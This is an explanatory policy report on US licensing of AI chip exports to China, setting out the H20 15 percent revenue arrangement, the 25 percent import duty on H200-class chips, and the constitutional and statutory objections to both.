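# Revenue-Sharing Conditions and Verification Conditions on US AI Chip Sales to China

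## How the United States licenses AI chip sales to China

The United States restricts exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Companies need a US government license to sell them there, and for several years the government's stated policy was to refuse most applications for the strongest chips. In August 2025, the government agreed to let two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December, President Trump announced a 25 percent charge on a much stronger class of chip. Some members of Congress and outside researchers wanted the government to require instead features or procedures that would show where the chips are, who uses them and for what.

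### Why Washington controls the chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. Developers connect thousands of them to train a model, which means fitting it to data, and later to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Many of the buyers are ordinary businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, gave its reasons for controlling the chips in the preamble to a rule of October 2023. It argued that models trained on them can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks military uses for commercial advances, blurs the line between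 civilian and military organizations. A buyer's name is therefore a poor guide to who will eventually use the chips.

A second argument concerns the total AI computing power each country would gain. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China from chips produced in 2026. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would shrink that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because the result depends on how much China buys and how much American companies use the newest chips' ability to calculate with low-precision numbers.

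Critics of the controls argue that Chinese companies cut off from American chips will build their own, and that sales would keep them dependent on American suppliers. IFP replies that Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand anyway, so imported chips would add to China's supply and displace very little domestic production. That is a good answer for the next few years, provided, as IFP says, that the United States and its allies maintain their separate controls on chipmaking equipment.

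### What a license is, and who decides

The legal basis for licensing these sales is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which BIS administers. The act gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) outlines its reach. US controls also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of American content, and another rule covers advanced chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. These rules matter because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

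Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the reason for controlling it and the destination. Most exports don't need one, but advanced AI chips sold to China do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, about $22.6 billion of American exports to China in 2020 involved goods on the control list, and BIS required licenses for only $478 million of that.

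A license application describes the item, the buyer and the intended use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies and departments*, officials consider the item and its end use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also each recommend approving the application, denying it or returning it without action, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a review by Congress's auditors. The auditors found that BIS's data systems did not give these departments easy access to all the relevant information about the parties.

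BIS is small for this work, with about 500 people covering everything from commercial aircraft to semiconductors. The lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) report in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that a series of longtime officials left during the administration's first year and that new regulations slowed. Any condition that calls for inspections or follow-up takes the remaining staff's time away from other work.

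The U.S. Code gives the government broad discretion to set conditions on conduct. The government may attach conditions or restrictions to a license, and may suspend or revoke it. The statute is much stricter about money. It forbids any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application, which raises doubts about the legality of both payment arrangements.

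The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review policy that BIS has published for that kind of item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them that its case is an exception. BIS clarified in 2023 that approval remains possible, but some lawyers describe the policy as "effectively barring" exports. Under case-by-case review, officials begin without a fixed answer. In March 2025, a US official explaining a move to case-by-case review for space exports cautioned that "it's not an automatic approval" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Reviewers would look at the specific transaction, including whether the technology could end up in a military program.

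In principle, officials could approve a sale under a presumption of denial or refuse the same sale under case-by-case review. The choice of policy matters in practice partly because it affects which companies apply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

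### How the rules measure a chip

BIS sorts chips chiefly by computing speed. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP). To find it, take the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiply by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on, and keep the highest result across all the formats the chip supports:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

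IFP puts the H200's performance at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It puts Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, at 296 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers because chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. This corrects for the difference only roughly. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and its GB300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 60,000. It performs 5,000 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers, which would give a TPP of 40,000. IFP found that in late 2025 leading developers were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed for training, so TPP overstated Blackwell's lead over the H200 for that purpose.

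A chip's usefulness also depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). When a model generates an answer, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly and is often idle until they arrive. Bandwidth therefore usually limits inference, while processing speed usually limits training, so a chip with a low TPP can still be very good at running models.

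### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 fits that description, and Nvidia made it because of the export rules. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips under a test that combined computing speed with the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the chip-to-chip link cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

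BIS concluded that such chips offered nearly the same training ability, and in October 2023 it dropped the chip-to-chip criterion from its test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a data-center chip needed an ordinary license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lighter procedure applied to other data-center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

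Nvidia announced the H20 the following month. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. It had fewer processing cores than the H100, the chip it was based on, but it kept fast memory, and the 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth.

The US government closed that gap in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the government told it on April 9 to obtain a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge against its earnings and that the requirement also covered AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308.

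The stop lasted about three months. In July both companies said the government would let them resume sales of the H20 and MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets, according to an Associated Press report published in Fortune, *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). By his account, permission to sell the chips was part of a deal with Beijing before the public heard of any payment by the companies.

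Nvidia did not weaken the H200 for China, as it did the H20, and American data centers use it. By IFP's figures, it computes six to seven times as fast as the H20, and its TPP is more than three times the level that triggers an ordinary license requirement. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. AMD's MI325X is just within both limits. Tom's Hardware calculates its TPP as 20,800, and AMD's *A New Standard in AI Performance* gives its memory bandwidth as 6,000 GB/s.

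| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Benchmark for the April 2025 requirement | Under the 2023 thresholds; needed a license from April 2025; release promised in July 2025 |
| AMD MI308 | – | – | Needed a license from April 2025, as an equivalent of the H20; release promised in July 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
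| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |

### What a government can ask for in return

In return for permitting a sale, a government can ask for money, signed assurances, or checks that someone else can carry out. A revenue-sharing condition requires the company to pay the US government a share of the revenue from the sale, either directly or through a tariff. Once the company has paid, it has met the condition, whatever happens to the chip afterwards.

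Signed assurances are statements by the seller or the buyer about who will use the chips and how. An exporter might confirm that the chips are not for a military user, or pass on the buyer's description of how it screens its own customers. These assurances constrain an American company, which US courts can reach, more than they constrain a buyer in China. Even the American company's liability for what happens to its exports depends on what it knew, according to the Congressional Research Service.

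A verification condition lets someone other than the buyer check where chips are, who uses them or what they compute. Examples include inspectors counting chips in a data center and chips that report their own location, if the technology works. A laboratory test before shipment does not qualify, even if the laboratory is independent, because it confirms what the chip is but not where it goes. BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China, so a license that grants a right to inspect may provide very little verification in practice.

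### Four questions for judging a condition

Barred users can get around a license in two main ways, diversion and remote access. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that the license does not allow. Remote access means using a chip over a network without possessing it, so a condition that covers only shipments does not prevent it. The 2023 rules restricted Chinese companies' purchases of controlled chips for their data centers abroad, but CSET observed at the time that those companies could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud providers.

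One test of a license condition is whether it tells the government where the chips are and what they are used for. This information is useful even when the condition doesn't directly prevent anything. An official who learns that a buyer's last thousand chips have gone missing can refuse to license the next thousand, which the official would otherwise probably approve.

The US government has the most power to set terms before the chips are delivered. BIS can revoke a license to stop further shipments, but chips already in a Chinese data center keep working. IFP estimates that recent generations of AI chips have stayed in use for training leading models for roughly four years, so much of a chip's value to the buyer comes after delivery.

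An export condition can also be judged by whether it builds anything that a later agreement between states could use. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit some use of AI computing, each would want to check the other's compliance using methods that both had reason to trust. Inspection routines and tamper-resistant reporting take time to develop, and an export condition could fund some of that work or give companies a reason to do it. This test is more speculative than the others because it depends on an agreement that may never come.

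## The 15 percent arrangement for the H20, August 2025

By the end of July 2025, the government had assured Nvidia and AMD that they could resume sales of the H20 and MI308, but the companies were still waiting for licenses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on August 6, and the Commerce Department began issuing licenses for the H20 two days later. On August 10, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) cited an unnamed source who said that both companies would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China.

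### How the price came to 15 percent

Trump confirmed the deal the next day. He told reporters that Huang had asked for permission to sell the H20 and that he had answered, "I want you to pay us as a country something," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Trump first asked for 20 percent, and they settled on 15. He also expected Huang to come back to discuss a weakened version of Blackwell.

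In this account, the payment is the price of the license, but the administration had already promised the licenses in July as part of its dealings with Beijing. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, described the 15 percent as an add-on and an opportunity to raise revenue (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

Nvidia had good commercial reasons to accept. After the April license requirement, it took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, about $1 billion less than it had first announced (Nvidia, 2025). Because it had already written the chips off, it would gain from almost any sale, even if it kept only 85 percent of the revenue. AMD had also recently written off $800 million, most of it related to the MI308.

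BIS seems to have had little part in the arrangement. One official told Export Compliance Daily that some of the agency's career staff, including lawyers, learned of it from the news. Those staff would normally write the terms of a license.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to expand the 15 percent arrangement. "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" he asked on Bloomberg TV on August 13. He also said that the fee had been the president's idea and that the money would help pay down the federal debt, according to Zafar's *Trump Administration Will Use NVIDIA's 15% China H20 GPU Sales Tax*. Analysts who spoke to Gordon expected the arrangement to be a one-off. Lawyers for exporters were less sure, and some wondered whether companies could now strike similar deals to supply buyers on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations that face special export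 restrictions.

### The revenue forecasts

The most quoted estimates ran to billions of dollars. HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308* started from 1.5 million H20 chips and $23 billion in sales, which implies about $15,300 per chip. Fifteen percent of those sales is $3.45 billion. Trump's opening demand of 20 percent would have brought in $4.6 billion, so on these numbers Huang's bargaining saved Nvidia $1.15 billion.

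The 1.5 million figure is an estimate of what Nvidia would have sold in China without the April restriction, not a count of orders it had in hand. Nvidia's own numbers are a better starting point. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending April 27, 2025, although the license requirement cut sales short. In August, the company told investors it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased, according to investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now*.

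| Basis | H20 sales | Government's 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million chips (HotHardware) | $23 billion | $3.45 billion |
| Four quarters at the early 2025 rate (Nvidia) | $18.4 billion | $2.76 billion |
| One quarter, Nvidia's August 2025 outlook (investingLive) | $2–5 billion | $300–750 million |

All of these figures assume that Chinese companies would buy the chips and that Nvidia would hand over the money.

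### The constitutional objection

The Constitution's Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It has no exception for national security or small taxes. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Associated Press that the administration could call the payment a fee, but 15 percent of sales revenue was a standard tax. He did not expect the arrangement to last, according to the report in Fortune.

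Two Supreme Court decisions show how strictly the courts read the clause. *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996) concerned a federal tax on insurance premiums that American companies paid to foreign insurers. IBM had insured its export shipments with foreign insurers and sought a refund. The government asked the Court to allow the tax because it did not single out exports, but the Court held that the clause bars even a nondiscriminatory tax when it falls on goods in the course of export. The H20 payment would be harder to defend than the insurance tax, because it applied only to exports, and only to those going to one country.

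The government might reply that the 15 percent was a user fee, a charge for something it provides to the exporter. The Supreme Court considered that kind of argument in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). Congress had imposed a charge of 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports and used the proceeds to maintain harbors. The Court accepted that the government can charge exporters for services, but it held unanimously that this charge was a tax when applied to exports, because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much harbor service the shipper uses.

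A charge of 15 percent of revenue has the same defect, and its rate is 120 times as high. Reviewing a license for $2 billion of chips does not cost ten times as much as reviewing one for $200 million. If the government had collected the forecast $3.45 billion, it would have received nearly $7 million for each of the roughly 500 people who work at BIS.

Officials could argue that the service was the permission itself, which is worth billions to Nvidia. But if courts accepted that argument, the Export Clause would mean very little, because the government could forbid any export and then sell exemptions for a percentage of the sale price.

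The chips' route to China offers a better defense. Factories in Taiwan make them, and Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly report to securities regulators, says the company stores a substantial portion of its products in Hong Kong and distributes them from there. A chip that goes from Taiwan to a Chinese data center by way of Hong Kong has arguably never been "exported from any State," even though US export rules cover it. That might defeat the constitutional claim for some shipments, but the administration would still need a statute authorizing the charge, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress.

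### The ban on license fees

ECRA bans fees "in connection with" a license application, which weighs against the legality of the arrangement. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky," even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

Her qualification matters because a side deal is the obvious way around the ban. The companies would owe the money on sales, after BIS had finished considering their applications. A BIS official noted that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. On a narrow reading of the statute, then, nobody had charged a fee for an application.

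That reading is hard to reconcile with Trump's account of a single exchange in which Huang asked for the release and Trump named a price. The Commerce Department began issuing the licenses two days later. The bargaining therefore took place while the government was still deciding on the applications, and the words "in connection with" are broad enough to cover it.

The government could also defend the payment as an exercise of its power to attach conditions to licenses. But if that power covered payments, BIS could avoid the ban on fees by processing every application for free and then charging for approval. Congress specifically prohibited fees, and a court would be unlikely to let a general power over conditions override that prohibition.

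For the H200, the administration later tried to avoid these objections by collecting its share as an import tariff.

### Was the payment voluntary?

The best defense of the arrangement is that nobody forced the companies to pay. A voluntary payment would be a gift, not a tax that the government "lays" or a fee that it "charges". The Treasury has long accepted gifts to reduce the public debt, and Bessent said the money would be used for that purpose. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official in the Biden administration, did not expect Nvidia or AMD to sue, because they had "agreed" to the deal.

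Harrell's point explains why a lawsuit was unlikely, but it does not settle whether the payment was lawful. Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China without a license, and the president who asked for the money controlled the agency that grants licenses. Nvidia also expected to need his approval again, for a version of Blackwell. A company in that position may agree to a payment it would not offer on its own. Trump said he wanted something in return for releasing the company from the restrictions, so he was not describing a gift.

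If BIS would withhold or revoke the license because the company refused to pay, the payment is a charge for permission, and both legal objections apply in full. If the company could refuse and keep its license, the payment might well be lawful, but it would no longer be a condition of the sale, and the government would have given up its means of collecting it.

The dispute never reached that point in court. IBM and U.S. Shoe sued to recover money they had already paid, but Nvidia had nothing to recover. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw "a very good chance" that courts would strike the arrangement down. Harrell expected other exporters to sue eventually if such fees became routine.

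### What Nvidia and AMD paid

Nvidia never publicly treated the 15 percent as money it owed. In a report filed in late August 2025, it wrote that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent of revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned investors that any request for a share could lead to litigation and raise its costs. It had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licenses. In the quarter that had just ended, it had sold some H20 inventory outside China but none to China (Fortune, 2025).

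Nvidia's position became much clearer on December 7, 2026, when the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) made public a sworn interview with the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. The leaders of two House committees had interviewed him as part of an investigation into how Nvidia complied with export controls. Teter testified that the administration had expected the 15 percent and that he had told it Nvidia would not pay, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." Gooding (2026), in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, reports that Teter cited both ECRA's ban on fees and the constitutional ban on export taxes. Teter said Nvidia had not shipped very much and had paid nothing on what it did ship.

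Teter's account is credible, although he had an interest in presenting Nvidia as a company that follows the law, especially to these committees. He gave it under oath, and it matches what Nvidia had told investors in a filing more than a year earlier. Both use the word "expectation." Nvidia wrote the filing before it had any licensed sales to pay on, so it was not inventing an excuse for a missed payment.

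It is harder to reconcile with Trump's statement that he and Huang had agreed on 15 percent. Perhaps Huang accepted a number in conversation, and the company's lawyers then waited for a legal instrument that never came. Teter said that when the administration discussed possible rates, Huang explained how each would affect the business, which falls short of promising to pay.

The refusal itself cost the Treasury little. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on the company's November 2025 earnings call that H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million. Fifteen percent of that is $7.5 million, about 0.2 percent of the $3.45 billion forecast. Most of the forecast revenue never came in because Chinese customers, under pressure from Beijing, did not buy the chips.

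It is less clear whether AMD paid the government 15 percent. The company did not answer reporters' questions when the news broke in August 2025. That December, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said AMD was prepared to pay the 15 percent on MI308 shipments to China. AMD then reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025, on which the government's share would be about $58 million. Teter could speak only for Nvidia, but if there was no regulation, as he said, AMD was just as free to refuse.

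### What the arrangement contained besides money

Nvidia described the licenses as covering "certain H20 products" for "certain China-based customers," so BIS was still approving particular buyers. BIS does not publish individual licenses, and these may have carried routine conditions on resale or end use. But the terms that Trump, Bessent and the companies discussed publicly in August 2025 concerned money and did not include a duty to report the chips' location or allow inspections.

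Nvidia's filing gives some further evidence, since it listed chip tracking and mechanisms to slow or disable chips among the conditions the government might impose in future. The company would have had difficulty supplying such information anyway. Teter told the committees that Nvidia did not know the location of every controlled chip it had shipped overseas and had limited visibility into how its Chinese customers used them, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026).

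The bookkeeping needed to collect a share of revenue could have shown the government how many H20s Nvidia sold and to whom. Those records end with the sale, so they would not reveal whether chips were later diverted or accessed remotely. Harrell worried that the money would give agencies "perverse budgetary incentives" to approve sales that harm national security.

Trump's only security argument was that the H20 was "obsolete" and that China already had an equivalent under another name. In April, his officials had restricted the same chip because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and Nvidia had not changed it since. A payment to the Treasury would not reduce that risk, and if Trump was right that the chip was obsolete, the government was charging Nvidia for relief from a rule it no longer had a reason to keep.

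## The 25 percent charge on the H200, December 2025 and January 2026

Nvidia could refuse to pay 15 percent on the H20 because no regulation required it. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip, in China and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America," as Taylor reports in *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (2026). Five weeks later he gave the administration a legal way to collect the money by imposing a 25 percent import duty that falls mainly on H200s and similar chips on their way to China.

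### From 50 percent to 25

On December 1, 2026, a day before two House committees questioned Teter, their leaders questioned Huang under oath. Huang told them Trump "started at 50 percent," according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15 percent, the rate for the H20. Trump then decided on 25 percent, and Huang accepted. Huang told the committees he would have liked a lower rate, but he called the chance to compete in China "a big gift." He valued the market Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year.

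Teter instead described Trump as "casting around" and asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent. According to Gooding, Huang's role was to explain the commercial consequences. AsiaOne reports that this exchange took place during the H200 talks and that Huang told Trump a 25 percent fee would make sales unviable.

Huang described an opening demand and a counteroffer, while Teter described the president thinking aloud and Huang answering his questions. The rates Teter listed do not include 50 percent. Huang also testified that he accepted a rate that, according to Teter, he had told the president would not work.

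Both men could be describing parts of a longer discussion. A seller who wants a lower price may well call the higher one unviable and then agree to it. The difference between their accounts matters legally because a company that negotiates a charge for permission looks as if it is buying a license. Nvidia's lawyer therefore had a reason to present Huang as someone who only supplied information. Huang described the result as a regulation, according to Taylor. "It is not a revenue share, and it's not an agreement," he testified.

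Huang's testimony has gaps. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 instances of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know." He also said he routinely deletes his messages and could not remember anyone taking notes in his Oval Office meetings, so documents may never settle the matter. But he was specific about the 50 percent figure, and he had little to gain by inventing a negotiation that makes the charge harder to defend in court.

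On either account, the talks were about how large a charge Nvidia's China business could bear. If the charge had been meant to pay for supervising the chips, or to offset the risk of selling them, the talks would have started from an estimate of those costs.

### The route through the United States

Trump's announcement did not oblige anyone to pay. On January 13, BIS issued the rule that moved the H200 to case-by-case review. The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export. On January 14, Trump signed a proclamation imposing the 25 percent duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict or tax imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. The duty took effect just after midnight.

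The Commerce Department had been investigating semiconductor imports since April 2025. It sent Trump its report on December 22, two weeks after he had announced the 25 percent charge, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The government has not released the report, but according to the proclamation's summary, American factories cannot meet domestic demand, which leaves the country dependent on foreign suppliers. Mondaq's *Initial section 232 actions on semiconductors critical minerals announced* says the report recommended continued trade talks and an immediate 25 percent duty, the same rate Trump had already announced, on "a very narrow category of semiconductors."

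The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for a Chinese customer, and an importer now brings the chip to the United States before it can go to China. The importer declares to Customs whether the chip falls within the proclamation's technical limits and what it is for. If no exemption applies, the importer owes 25 percent of the chip's value. The laboratory then tests the chip, and if BIS grants a license, the exporter sends it to China.

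The testing rule brings the chips into the United States, and the proclamation imposes an import duty on them when they arrive. Without the rule, Nvidia could ship them from Taiwan to China through Hong Kong and owe no US duty. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) concludes that the combination of the rule and the proclamation "effectively imposes a 25 percent export fee."

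For the charge to raise money, the government also had to disallow drawback, a customs provision that usually lets importers reclaim most of the duty on goods they later export, since those goods never compete in the home market. Otherwise, it would have refunded nearly everything it collected on China-bound H200s. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* rules out drawback for this duty.

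### Which chips owe the duty

The duty applies to chips in two narrow performance ranges. The first, which includes the H200, covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The second covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s, and White & Case thinks it is aimed at AMD's MI325X.

These ranges are much narrower than the limits for case-by-case review in the export rule. Nvidia's older H100 qualifies for review but falls outside the duty because its memory is slower. CNAS found that only the H200 and MI325X fall under both the rule and the duty, and assumed that the administration would license only chips on which it collects the 25 percent.

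Most chips that stay in the United States are exempt. An importer owes nothing on chips for:

- large American data centers;
- repairs and replacements;
- research and development;
- startups;
- consumer electronics and civilian industry, outside data centers;
- the public sector.

The Commerce Secretary can add other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain, according to EY (2026).

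The data center exemption leaves out smaller facilities, because U.S. Customs and Border Protection defines an American data center as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established company that wants a few hundred H200s for a smaller one would have to qualify under another exemption or pay the duty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in a passage quoted by the trade association ECIA, expected "non-privileged importers" to pay as well as exporters, but White & Case thinks the duty is unlikely to reach chips that stay in the country. If some domestic buyers pay it, the government could more easily argue that the charge is a real import duty.

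### Does the detour make the charge legal?

An import duty avoids some of the problems with the H20 payment. It rests on a statute, Section 232, and a published proclamation. Customs collects it at the border, outside the licensing process, so the government can argue that it is not a fee for a license application. The government can also argue that the Export Clause, which restricts taxes on exports, does not prevent it from taxing a chip on arrival. BIS decides separately whether the chip may later leave.

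An import tariff is hard to distinguish from an export tax when the chip enters the United States only to be re-exported. If two H200s arrive on the same plane, one for a large data center in Texas and one for Alibaba, the 25 percent charge applies only to the second, because it is going abroad. Nvidia cannot reclaim the money when the chip leaves, and Trump had announced the charge as a share of sales to China before anyone described it as a tariff. If the Supreme Court looked at how the charge works rather than what it is called, as it did in the U.S. Shoe case, it would probably find a tax on exports.

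The government's best defense of the H20 payment under the Export Clause was that the chips never passed through an American state. It cannot use that defense for the H200, because those chips are routed through the United States and leave for China from an American laboratory.

ECRA's ban on license fees also remains a problem for the charge. To meet the license conditions, an exporter must have the chips tested in the United States, and importing them triggers the duty. Customs collects the duty, but the payment still looks like a cost "in connection with" the license.

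Companies may also be able to avoid the duty by using foreign trade zones, which are sites in the United States where they can store and handle goods that have not formally entered the country for customs purposes. Under the Customs guidance, covered chips in a zone owe the duty "upon entry for consumption." Read literally, that could mean that chips tested in a zone and then sent abroad owe nothing. BIS could respond by refusing to license them, but it would then be making payment a condition of the license, which the tariff was supposed to avoid.

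A separate question is whether the charge fits the purpose of Section 232. The proclamation cites dependence on foreign chips as a threat to national security, but an H200 that stops in the United States for a test and continues to China does not add to that dependence. BIS itself requires the chips to enter the United States, and the president then taxes that import as part of his response to the threat. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) in November 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, called the arrangement "what appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system." They also argued that Trump had used Section 232 against its purpose.

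Wyden and Neal are political opponents of the administration, and their letter opened an investigation but did not settle the law. The government has a reasonable reply on Section 232, because courts have generally given presidents wide latitude under it and the proclamation presents this duty as a first step that may lead to broader tariffs. This reply is much weaker against the Export Clause, because a statute cannot authorize a tax that the Constitution forbids.

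A company that has paid the duty could sue for a refund, but the companies with the best claim also need the government's permission for their next sale. Huang does not sound eager to sue. When asked about a similar 25 percent charge on Blackwell chips, he said that Nvidia would "of course comply," Cameron reports.

### What 25 percent does to the price

A 25 percent duty can cost less than a 25 percent share of revenue. Take an illustrative price of $30,000 for one chip. If the government takes a quarter of the revenue, the seller keeps $22,500. To get back to $30,000, the seller has to charge a price P such that

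P × (1 − 0.25) = $30,000

which gives $40,000. The price has to rise by a third, because the government also takes a quarter of the increase.

A 25 percent duty on a chip with a customs value of $30,000 is $7,500. If the seller adds that to the price, the buyer pays $37,500 and the seller still keeps $30,000. The government's share of the final price is then 20 percent.

| Arrangement | Buyer pays | Government receives | Seller keeps |
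|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| 25 percent revenue share, same price | $30,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 |
| 25 percent revenue share, seller's income restored | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 25 percent duty on $30,000, same price | $30,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 |
| 25 percent duty on $30,000, added to the price | $37,500 | $7,500 | $30,000 |

The duty is 25 percent of the value Customs accepts for the chip, so its advantage depends on how Customs determines that value. If Customs used the full price to the Chinese customer, the duty would rise whenever the seller raised the price, and the seller would again need to charge $40,000. If the importer could declare a lower value, perhaps based on a transfer between two companies in the same group, the government would get less than the 25 percent of sales that Trump promised. A declared value of $20,000 would produce a duty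 of $5,000, or one-sixth of a $30,000 sale.

### What the duty has raised

The government appears to have collected much more from the H200 than from the H20, but it has not published an account of the money. The best available figures come from Taylor, a former Homeland Security official and prominent critic of Trump. He found $955 million in duties on this class of chips in Customs statistics through early November 2026. At a 25 percent rate, that implies about $3.8 billion of imports.

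Taylor reads Nvidia's filings as showing no licensed sales through April, a very small amount over the summer, and $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. He estimates Nvidia's part of the duty at between $600 million, which is 25 percent of that $2.4 billion, and $820 million.

On those estimates, at least $135 million of the duty came from other sources. AMD may have paid some of it on the MI325X, and domestic buyers who did not qualify for an exemption may have paid some too. The $955 million figure may change, because importers can correct or contest a duty after Customs assesses it. Taylor has strong political views, but his estimate for Nvidia is close to what the company's sales would produce at the announced rate.

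Taylor asks whether the money reached the Treasury or paid for Trump's own projects, but he gives no evidence that anyone diverted it. He reports that in nearly twelve hours of questioning, no member of the committees asked Huang how much Nvidia had paid.

### Who bears the cost

The importer owes the duty, but Nvidia can try to pass it on to Chinese customers, and whether Nvidia succeeds depends on what other chips they can buy. CNAS reports that Chinese AI companies describe the shortage of advanced chips as the main limit on their progress. Such companies may accept a higher price, at least while Chinese chipmakers cannot supply enough chips.

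Nvidia could also absorb the charge and still make a large profit. Its gross margin was about 75 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs $7,500 to make and brings in $22,500 of gross profit. Paying the whole duty, also $7,500, would cut that profit by a third to $15,000, which is still half the selling price.

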